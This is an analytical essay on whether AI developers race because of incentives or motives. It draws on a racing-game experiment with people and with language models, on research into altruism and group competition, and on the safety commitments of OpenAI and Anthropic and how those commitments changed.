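Each player acted as a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earned money immediately.

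| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Between rounds, each player could see the other's last choice, progress, earnings and risk.

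The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk and kept their earnings from the rounds.

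The maximum risk changes the kind of game people are playing. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show expected earnings for players who stick to one choice throughout a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

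At a maximum risk of 10%, there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, players limited to these two plans are in a trust dilemma. A selfish player should be safe if they are at least 68% sure that the rival will be safe when the maximum risk is 60%, or at least 3% sure when it is 90%. Altruism would matter most at 60%, where an altruism weight of 1/2 lowers the required confidence to 23% and a weight of 1 lowers it to under 1%. The researchers did not test maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, where the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

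Players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which made steady caution easy to exploit. Against a rival who is safe for nine rounds, a player who is unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead. Even at the 90% level, this player wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and earns about 99 on average instead of 59.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. To measure that attitude before the race, they had each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

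Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. People who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe than those who had picked safer ones.

The first result suggests that people in a race don't simply follow their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han built a new evolutionary model of their game, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its predictions in *Humans Are More Diverse*. At the model's main setting, unsafe play should almost vanish when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%.

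| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

The model came closest to the human data when its players responded only weakly to payoffs and tried a random strategy 5% of the time. A large change in the private cost of recklessness had little visible effect on the human participants, perhaps because they found the odds hard to work out or did not much mind losing £2.

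The researchers added the 10% level later, after people did not play as expected. People chose Unsafe more often there than at each of the other levels, and these differences were statistically significant in a simple comparison. But about 69% of the players at the 10% level were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the levels were no longer significant.

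They then looked for other patterns in the data. They had not planned these exploratory analyses in advance, so chance findings are more likely. The next table compares their fullest exploratory model with the model they had registered for testing attitudes to risk, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. A positive number means the factor goes with more unsafe choices.

| Factor | Exploratory model | Registered model |
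|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player was unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Player was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p between 0.05 and 0.1) | Not included |

The strongest exploratory finding is the link between a player's choice and the rival's last move. For a player who had just been safe, the coefficient of 0.607 means that a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival was safe rises to about 65% after the rival was unsafe. The effect is less than half as large in the registered model, so some of it may reflect differences between pairs rather than a direct response to the rival's last move.

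The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is no longer significant if the model leaves out the first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, with more unsafe play when ahead.

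A player's position is hard to separate from their past behaviour in this game, because a player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. A player who leads by one step has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times. Players in the lead have therefore taken more risks than their rivals, whatever effect leading has on them.

### What the results say about motives

People who respond to an unsafe move with one of their own may simply be protecting their chance of winning, as the structural explanation implies. They might have stayed safe with a more careful partner. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation rather than focus on individual risk.

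But a person with a sense of fairness would also respond in kind, as the fair-minded player in the prisoner's dilemma did. Fernández Domingos and Han compare their players to people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, who often cooperate with those who cooperate and retaliate against those who don't. If players respond to each other like this, a few more people who play safely from the start and keep doing so could lead their rivals to play more safely too. On this reading, the moral and structural explanations are both partly right, since a player's character would affect how a race begins and the rival's conduct would affect how it continues.

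The first-round choice gives this reading some support. Players make it before seeing any of their rival's moves, so it can't be a response to them. Those who began with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later, even after the researchers controlled for the rival's last move and the state of the race. This could reflect a stable disposition, though the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

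Pham and colleagues, whose team includes both of the experiment's researchers, also found that people played very differently under the same rules. They sorted the players into four loose groups. The two largest were cautious starters (39%) and aggressive starters who tended to respond to their rivals (50%). When they separately grouped players by their exact sequence of moves, attitudes to risk differed between groups but did not predict how often people chose Unsafe overall. The boundaries between the four groups are blurred, and much of the variety may be noise. The rival's last move, the player's own last move, position, maximum risk and round number together predicted people's choices only slightly better than guessing.

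Players may be disposed to start with Unsafe because they are selfish, but also because they expect their rival to be unsafe or misunderstand the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han asked the players afterwards what they had expected of their competitor, but they report no analysis of the answers. They also didn't measure altruism, though other researchers have done so in different games. So the experiment can't show whether more altruistic people would have raced less.

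Players who chose Unsafe in the game also put only their own earnings at risk. The choice did reduce the rival's earnings by 0.4 units in that round, less than a penny, and lowered their chance of winning, as competing harder would in any contest. In an AI race, the moral objection to cutting corners is that it endangers other people. Someone who gambles with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with a stranger's, but the experiment didn't test this.

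The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because everyone had a rival and the same prize. To find out, the researchers would need some people to play alone, or for a prize that did not depend on finishing first. They also did not assign the rival's moves or the players' positions at random, so they warn against reading the links between one round and the next as cause and effect.

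### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported an experiment in which language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, played the same game. A program gave each model the rules and the state of the race, asked for a choice, and worked out the results. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People's play varied much more than that of most models. For example, all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two of the eleven patterns the researchers identified.

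A language model's character is easier to change than a person's, because a sentence in its instructions can describe the executive it should play. Pham and colleagues wrote two such descriptions that bear directly on whether more cooperative people would defuse the race. One is of a cooperative executive who believes that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and the other is of an adversarial executive who believes that each firm can gain only at the other's expense. But they report no results for this pair in the main text or the appendix.

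Pham and colleagues do report how models played when given descriptions of an executive's appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 84% of the time without a description, 3% with the two most cautious ones and 99% with the two boldest. Among people, however, attitude to risk, as measured by a gamble before the race, had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). Pham and colleagues point out that a description and a measured attitude are different things. The model receives the description as an instruction in every round, whereas the gamble measured something about the person before the race. A cooperative description might change a model's play just as much without showing that a more cooperative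 person would behave differently under pressure.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it could reconstruct the current state of the race only 37% of the time, update it correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculate an expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not run this full test on the models they compared with people, and those models may have understood the game better.

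The same small model's choices also depended on the story the researchers used to describe the race. Under the same rules, its share of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story made a difference only if P stood for Safe.

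## Experiments on altruistic people and rival groups

Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure their players' altruism, but psychologists have studied personality in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games since the 1960s. Psychologists have also had groups play these games against each other, which is closer to a race between companies or states.

### Whether prosocial people cooperate more

In these games, researchers have studied social value orientation more than any other trait. It describes how people divide money between themselves and someone else. For example, a person might choose between both people getting 8, or getting 10 while the other person gets 4. Someone who picks the equal split gives up 2 so that the other person gains 4, which fits an altruism weight α above 1/2. Researchers call people who usually choose this way prosocials. Individualists take whatever pays them most,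 and competitors will give up money to stay further ahead of the other person.

Prosocials cooperate more. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The largest review since then, *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), covers 770 studies of six games and 51 traits. Of those traits, social value orientation had the strongest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26, based on nearly 43,000 people.

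If half of all players cooperate and the players are split into a more prosocial half and a less prosocial half, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about 63% of the more prosocial half cooperate, compared with 37% of the less prosocial half. More than a third of the more prosocial half would still defect. The correlation also varies a lot between studies. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that in a new study it would probably lie between 0 and 0.53.

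Even the correlation of 0.26 may be too high, because most tests of social value orientation are themselves small games with imaginary money. Part of the correlation may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Questionnaires about character predict behaviour less well than these tests do.

| Trait | Correlation with prosocial behaviour |
|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 0.26 |
| Proneness to guilt | 0.22 |
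| Honesty-humility (being fair and unwilling to exploit others) | 0.20 |
| Concern for others | 0.16 |
| Tendency to trust | 0.14 |
| Empathy | 0.12 |
| Altruism | 0.11 |
| Competitiveness | −0.12 |
| Greed | −0.16 |

With the 0.11 for altruism, the same calculation gives about 55% against 45%. A board that used an altruism questionnaire to choose its chief executive would therefore learn little about how that person would play even these simple games. A smaller analysis by Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), also called *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, covered 15 experiments and likewise found that agreeable people behaved more prosocially, as did people open to new experiences.

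Balliet and colleagues found a correlation between social value orientation and cooperation of 0.39 when players received no money for their choices and 0.23 when they did. This gives some support to the idea that people are generous only when it costs them nothing. In the later and much larger review, however, payment made almost no difference to the correlations for most of the traits tested, including social value orientation.

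Thielmann and colleagues also found that traits such as honesty-humility and social value orientation predicted behaviour better when the players' interests conflicted more. This favours the moral explanation of the race, since character seems to matter more when people can gain more by exploiting others. But honesty-humility correlated more strongly with giving in the dictator game (0.26), where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, than with cooperation in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma (0.18). Someone willing to share may still defect in a dilemma for fear that the other player will.

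These correlations compare different people, so they don't show how much one person would change if they became more altruistic. Thielmann and colleagues also left out coordination games, which include the trust dilemma. If the AI race is a trust dilemma, their results apply to it only indirectly. The experiments also don't show that motives matter more than incentives, because rewards and punishments raise cooperation in social dilemmas by a roughly similar amount.

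### Groups compete more than individuals

Most of those experiments paired one person with another, but executives and presidents act for a group. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals playing each other and groups playing each other, and found that groups were generally more competitive, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect.

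In *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, Takemura and Yuki collected results from a series of American prisoner's dilemma experiments in which, on average, individuals made the competitive choice 15% of the time and groups 51%. In their own experiment, 160 Japanese students played ten rounds, either alone or in groups of three that had to agree on each choice. The individuals competed 26% of the time and the groups 50%.

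Takemura and Yuki tripled the groups' payoffs so that each member could earn as much as someone playing alone. The groups still competed more, though their members had no greater financial incentive. The groups also probably didn't just happen to contain more selfish people. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, randomly assigned 398 students to play as individuals or as group members, and the group members again competed more. So people of the same character, with much the same to gain, compete more when they act for a group. Neither the moral explanation nor a structural one based only on payoffs would predict this.

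Wildschut and Insko list five possible reasons why groups compete more than individuals do. People may trust a group less than they trust a person, and compete to protect themselves. Their teammates may support them in taking advantage of outsiders, or being in a group may let them avoid blame. They may think that loyalty requires them to compete. Or they may want the money for themselves and excuse their behavior by saying that it helps their teammates, which Wildschut and Insko call altruistic rationalization.

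How much people compete also depends on whether they face an individual or a group. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, individuals playing against individuals competed least, and groups playing against groups competed most. When a group played against an individual, the level of competition was in between, and the group and the individual did not differ significantly. An unusually cooperative or altruistic person who doesn't represent a group might therefore still compete more against a company than against another person.

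### Loyalty as a cause of competition

*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) tested whether people compete because they think their own side expects it. Female students talked with their opponent for a minute, then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma over a video link. Some played for themselves, and others played as members of a three-person team that would share its winnings. Half of the students expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the two people on their side of the room, while the other half expected their choice to remain anonymous.

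The table shows what the students did and believed. The third column is calculated from, on average, how many of the two people on their side they expected to compete.

| Condition | Competed | Share of own side expected to compete | Thought own side wanted them to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, anonymous | 17% | 38% | 22% |
| Individuals, accountable | 14% | 40% | 14% |
| Team members, anonymous | 26% | 57% | 50% |
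| Team members, accountable | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Accountability made no significant difference to individuals, but it nearly doubled competition among team members. Without it, team members were not significantly more competitive than individuals. Many team members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, and those who had to face their teammates were more likely to act on that belief.

Students were also wrong about what others would do. In anonymous teams, they expected 57% of their teammates to compete, but only 26% of students in that condition did. Executives may likewise overestimate how much their staff or investors want to race. If so, a company could slow down somewhat once its members told each other what they wanted, even if nobody's motives changed.

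*Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* (Pinter, Insko and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether better leaders would help. Leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals did. Leaders who were very prone to guilt competed no more than individuals when they did not have to answer to their group, which removed the usual gap, but they were more competitive when they did.

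This supports both sides of the debate, because conscience mattered but was not enough when a leader had to answer to a group that wanted to win. That describes most chief executives, who answer to boards and investors, and elected politicians, who answer to voters. This doesn't mean leaders should answer to nobody, since removing outside checks would also free leaders with no conscience. Answering to people on both sides, or to a public that would share in any disaster, might have the opposite effect from answering to one's own side.

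In *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (1995), group members made fewer competitive choices when they expected the other group to learn how each of them had voted. In a 2003 review, Wildschut and colleagues found that the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals was smaller when the opponent reliably reciprocated both cooperation and competition, when group members decided separately, and when the conflict of interest was mild. According to *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences*, researchers have also reduced competition between groups by indirectly leading players to think about later consequences.

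Free communication between the players, however, was associated with a larger gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals. Talking could make groups more competitive, or it could help individuals cooperate. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that talks between rival companies or governments will work as well as talks between two people.

Power may increase competition. Wildschut and Insko changed the payoffs so that one side had more control over its own earnings or over the other side's. In both cases the more powerful side competed more, whether it was a person or a group. They also describe an earlier experiment in which three groups folded paper figures to sell, and one group could take the others' figures without paying. That group earned more than the others and treated them with "remarkable callousness". If AI developers behave the same way, a front-runner with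 a comfortable lead may compete harder, even though such a lead would let it be careful in the 2013 race model.

### Helping one's own side with and without harming the other

Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group, even in ways that harm another group. In an ordinary contest between groups, it is hard to distinguish from hatred of the other group, because helping one side hurts the other. Someone who contributes nothing may be selfish or may not want to hurt anybody.

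A game with three options separates these motives. Each group member can keep some money, spend it to help only their own group, or spend it to help their own group just as much while also taking money from the other group. An older version has only the first and third options.

This example, which is original to this reference, has two groups of three. A unit of money is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. If the player spends it on the group, each member, including the player, gets 1. The harmful option gives the group the same benefit but also takes 1 from each of the three people in the other group. The table shows the value of each choice to players with different altruism weights for teammates and outsiders.

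| Player | Weight on teammates | Weight on outsiders | Keep | Help own group only | Help own group and harm the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parochial altruist | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Impartial altruist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Loyal and hostile | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

In the older game, the egoist harms nobody, because a person who fights for the group loses more than they gain. The parochial altruist joins the attack without ill will towards the victims, and the impartial altruist stays out. Making egoists more altruistic would therefore increase the conflict if they came to care only about their own group, but not if they cared equally about outsiders.

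Staff at an AI company may face a similar choice. An engineer devoted to colleagues or country might agree to work every weekend to beat a rival laboratory, while a selfish one might refuse. Rivalry can also make people more devoted to their group. In prisoner's dilemmas within a group, people are almost twice as likely to cooperate with their teammates when the group is competing with another.

Once players can help their own group without harming the other, only a hostile player has a positive reason to do harm. Experiments with the three-option game suggest that most people who contribute are not hostile. When attacking the other group means actively taking something from it, love of one's own group seems to be the main motive and hatred of the other group a smaller one. In one version, two groups of three played repeatedly, some of them after a period of heightened conflict. Conflict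 between the groups fell significantly when players could help their own side without harming the other.

The participants in such experiments are often strangers put into groups for an hour, so they have little reason to hate each other. Weisel and Böhm, in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used football fans and supporters of political parties instead. They also created a version in which players could help their own group with or without helping the other. Hostility played a larger part in that version, especially between groups with a lot of enmity. People who would not take money from a rival were more willing to withhold help.

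In an AI race, a developer with a similar attitude might refuse to sabotage a competitor but also refuse to share a method for making systems safer. It is less clear whether racing itself feels like doing harm. A developer that cuts corners on safety endangers its rival and everyone else, but its staff may see their work as building a product or protecting their country. People also tend to sacrifice more to defend their group than to attack another, and both sides in a race can believe they are defending themselves.

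The AI race may also offer no way to help one side without harming the other. If only one side can be first, anything that raises a developer's chance of winning lowers its rival's. This makes the race more like the older game, in which parochial altruists attack. An agreement to divide the benefits would make it more like the newer game. People who care mainly about their own side could then help it without trying to get ahead, and the experiments suggest that many would gladly do so.

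### From students to executives and governments

The people in these experiments were mostly young and had little at stake. The median age in the studies that Thielmann and colleagues reviewed was 23, and nearly three quarters of those studies took place in a laboratory. In the accountability experiment, each student took home an extra £1 whatever she chose. Executives are older, have competed for their positions and may behave differently from students. Larger stakes could make them more selfish, but could also make them think harder about the consequences.

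The finding that groups are more competitive than individuals probably applies to other settings better than any particular percentage does. Besides the American and Japanese experiments, Wildschut and Insko cite similar results from the Netherlands and from studies in which people kept diaries of their daily lives. Real organisations also have several features that increase competition in the laboratory, such as joint decisions and leaders who answer to their own side. But they deal with the same rivals for years, can sign contracts or treaties, and employ people to predict how a rival will respond. These differences could make them more cooperative than two groups of students who will never meet again.

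The benefit of impartial altruism is harder to estimate. Its effect on individuals is modest but well established, and guilt-prone leaders show that people can still act on conscience in a group. But a correlation measured in games for small sums can't show what a chief executive would do if holding back might destroy the company, or what a president would do if it might leave the country unable to defend itself against a rival.

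These games also include only the two competing sides. In a test closer to the AI race, two groups would compete for a prize, and competing could impose a loss on a third group that had no part in the decision. Someone loyal only to their own group would have no reason to hold back for the third group's sake, but an impartial altruist would have one.

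## AI companies founded to make AI safe

The founders of OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) said they were entering AI to benefit people outside the industry, and they tried to turn that motive into rules that would hold even when a lot of money was at stake. Their conduct therefore tests the moral explanation more directly than any game played for small sums, though there are only two cases and nobody can rerun them.

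### Why OpenAI's founders entered

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In Tan's model, even a perfect altruist deploys first if it is sure its rival will deploy and believes itself the safer of the two.

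OpenAI (2015) was gentler in its public announcement, where it described itself as a non-profit that didn't need to make money. It warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly, and said it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

In private, the founders wrote more about who would control AI than about accidents. In February 2016, Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because he thought the laboratory wanted one mind to rule the world. A year and a half later, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis,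 might create one. This attitude corresponds to high enmity in the 2013 race model.

Private emails are better evidence of motives than press releases, but Altman was writing to a possible donor who already feared Google, and he may have chosen his argument to suit that donor.

Someone who accepts these fears could respond by campaigning for regulation or doing safety research on other people's systems. OpenAI rejected this approach in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, arguing that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough without a place at the cutting edge. By July 2017, the founders' wish to make AI safe had already become a reason to win. Sutskever wrote that month that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, about eight times as many processors as it had, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

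### Why Anthropic's founders entered

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they believed AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident it would go well. Anthropic added that it may be hard to build safe and controllable systems that are nearly as intelligent and aware of their surroundings as their designers.

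A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted a passage that they attributed to Anthropic without giving a source. It describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The passage is an unusually plain statement of the saviour premium.

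The two companies also had a reason to build advanced models that does not depend on distrusting rivals, which was to do safety research on them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic should do safety research on models reasonably close to the best, without racing ahead or building models far bigger than other people's. A company could do this research while always staying a little behind the leader, unless it also wanted to keep less careful developers from leading.

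Musk gave a moral reason for helping to create OpenAI, writing in 2016 that he did it so that no one company or person would control AI. In 2023 he signed the March letter asking for a pause and also founded xAI, a competing laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

### What their entry did to the race

OpenAI's launch immediately made researchers more expensive. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to everyone he had recruited, and he asked Musk whether he could add $100,000 to $200,000 to each person's yearly pay. The founders raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to offer even more, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them.

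OpenAI was meant as a counterweight to Google, but within nine years of its founding it had also given rise to three more competitors. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, Musk had been one of its co-chairs before he founded xAI, and Sutskever left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

The effect on pace is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI. Ethics Unwrapped notes that critics blame OpenAI's rapid releases for starting an "AI arms race", and that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, called the pace of its own chatbot's release "frantic". But Google would have been a formidable developer anyway. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that one of its research groups had about 100,000 processors, while OpenAI had 600. Without OpenAI, Google might have built much the same systems at much the same time and released them later.

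Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI might be making things worse. He argued that if OpenAI could not really compete with Google but kept publishing its research, Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* raises a similar objection to Anthropic. The commenter guesses that people inside the company feel the race is out of their control, so taking part seems better than doing nothing, but thinks this still speeds the race up.

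### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI made this commitment because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

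In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome. If the laboratory in second place will help the leader instead of trying to overtake it, the leader can be careful without losing its place. In the 2013 model, it could then choose total safety, however small its lead.

The clause has two weaknesses. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and its founders had entered the field because they thought the leading laboratory did not meet that standard. A developer that thinks itself the safest will never decide that a rival qualifies. The clause also applies only when a rival is visibly ahead. If three laboratories are level, each can reasonably say that no other project is about to get there first.

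OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026 but no longer presented it as its guide. In April, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles without mentioning the Charter or its clause about stepping aside, and in June OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those five. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have given up the race by itself, whereas Altman describes a joint effort that depends on the others. The joint effort may well be more realistic, but he doesn't specify what would trigger it.

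### Non-profit control and the removal of Sam Altman

Non-profit control was the more important safeguard. The founders chose a non-profit so that nobody would have a financial claim on the outcome. In 2019, OpenAI created a structure that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge, and most of its directors were independent and held no equity. If directors with nothing to gain from speed can overrule everyone else, the motives of staff and investors matter less.

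On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job.

By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of them in a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signatories also claimed that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". One of them, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote that without the two men there would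 be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman on 21 November. Brockman also returned, and three of the directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats: Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

The evidence that this was a fight between safety and speed is indirect. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to investigate, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm attributed the decision to remove Altman to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

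Testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 tied trust more closely to safety. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including safe AGI. McCauley said she had joined a board whose structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors. By 2023, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), doubts were growing about whether that board had meaningful oversight of the commercial side, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. If directors cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, they cannot judge whether a system is safe, even if nobody has yet released a dangerous one.

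The directors seem to have failed because they did not control the researchers or the computing power, not because of their motives. They had the legal authority to remove Altman, but if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have continued the same work at a company with no charter and no non-profit board. A director who cared only about humanity could therefore have voted to bring Altman back. The staff's motives are harder to judge. Some may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, but those who signed the letter accused the board of lacking care for "our mission and employees", and many of them presumably believed it.

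Sutskever confirmed in court that the remaining directors had also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The merger would have largely served the purpose of the Charter's clause, since one competitor would have stopped competing and put its resources under the other's control. Sutskever was "not excited" about the idea, and the merger did not happen.

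OpenAI reorganised its finances again in 2025. David Schizer, a non-profit expert paid by Musk's lawyers to testify, assumed that their account of the facts was correct. He thought that the non-profit had given up significant value in this deal, and in a 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the non-profit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked what part of the mission it could not afford. This does not fully answer the worry about control, since a charity can be very rich and still have little say over how fast its subsidiary moves. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which, as Michigan Public (2026) noted, left open whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission.

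### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's main commitment was a simpler one, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It made this pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and removed it in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

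That condition fits the 2013 model, in which a leader that is barely ahead can take almost no safety precautions without falling behind. Even a perfectly altruistic laboratory could have made the same change if it trusted none of its rivals, so the change doesn't have to reflect badly on the company's motives.

However, a laboratory that will pause only when it is well ahead gives its rivals no reason to hold back, whereas an offer to pause if they did would give them one, as in a trust dilemma. If every developer would pause only when well ahead, the rule could bind only the leader, and in a close race it would bind nobody. OpenAI's clause applied to a laboratory that had fallen behind, and Anthropic's condition applies to one that is well ahead. Neither clearly covers competitors who are level, which is the most dangerous case in the 2013 model.

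Rivals could have relied on Anthropic's original pledge only if they expected Anthropic to keep it even when doing so hurt the company. Since Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, rivals have less reason to expect this of any voluntary promise, even a sincere one.

### What the founders gave up

A stated motive is hard to tell from advertising unless people sacrifice something for it, and early staff at OpenAI gave up a good deal of money. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding members, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to an email from Brockman. OpenAI's founding team got $275,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's companies. By the valuation Brockman used for newer recruits, that share was worth about $260,000 a year, so the whole package was less than half of Facebook's offer.

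Both companies have also held back models. In 2019, before it had a commercial product, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it worried about misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to release systems step by step and learn from how people use them.

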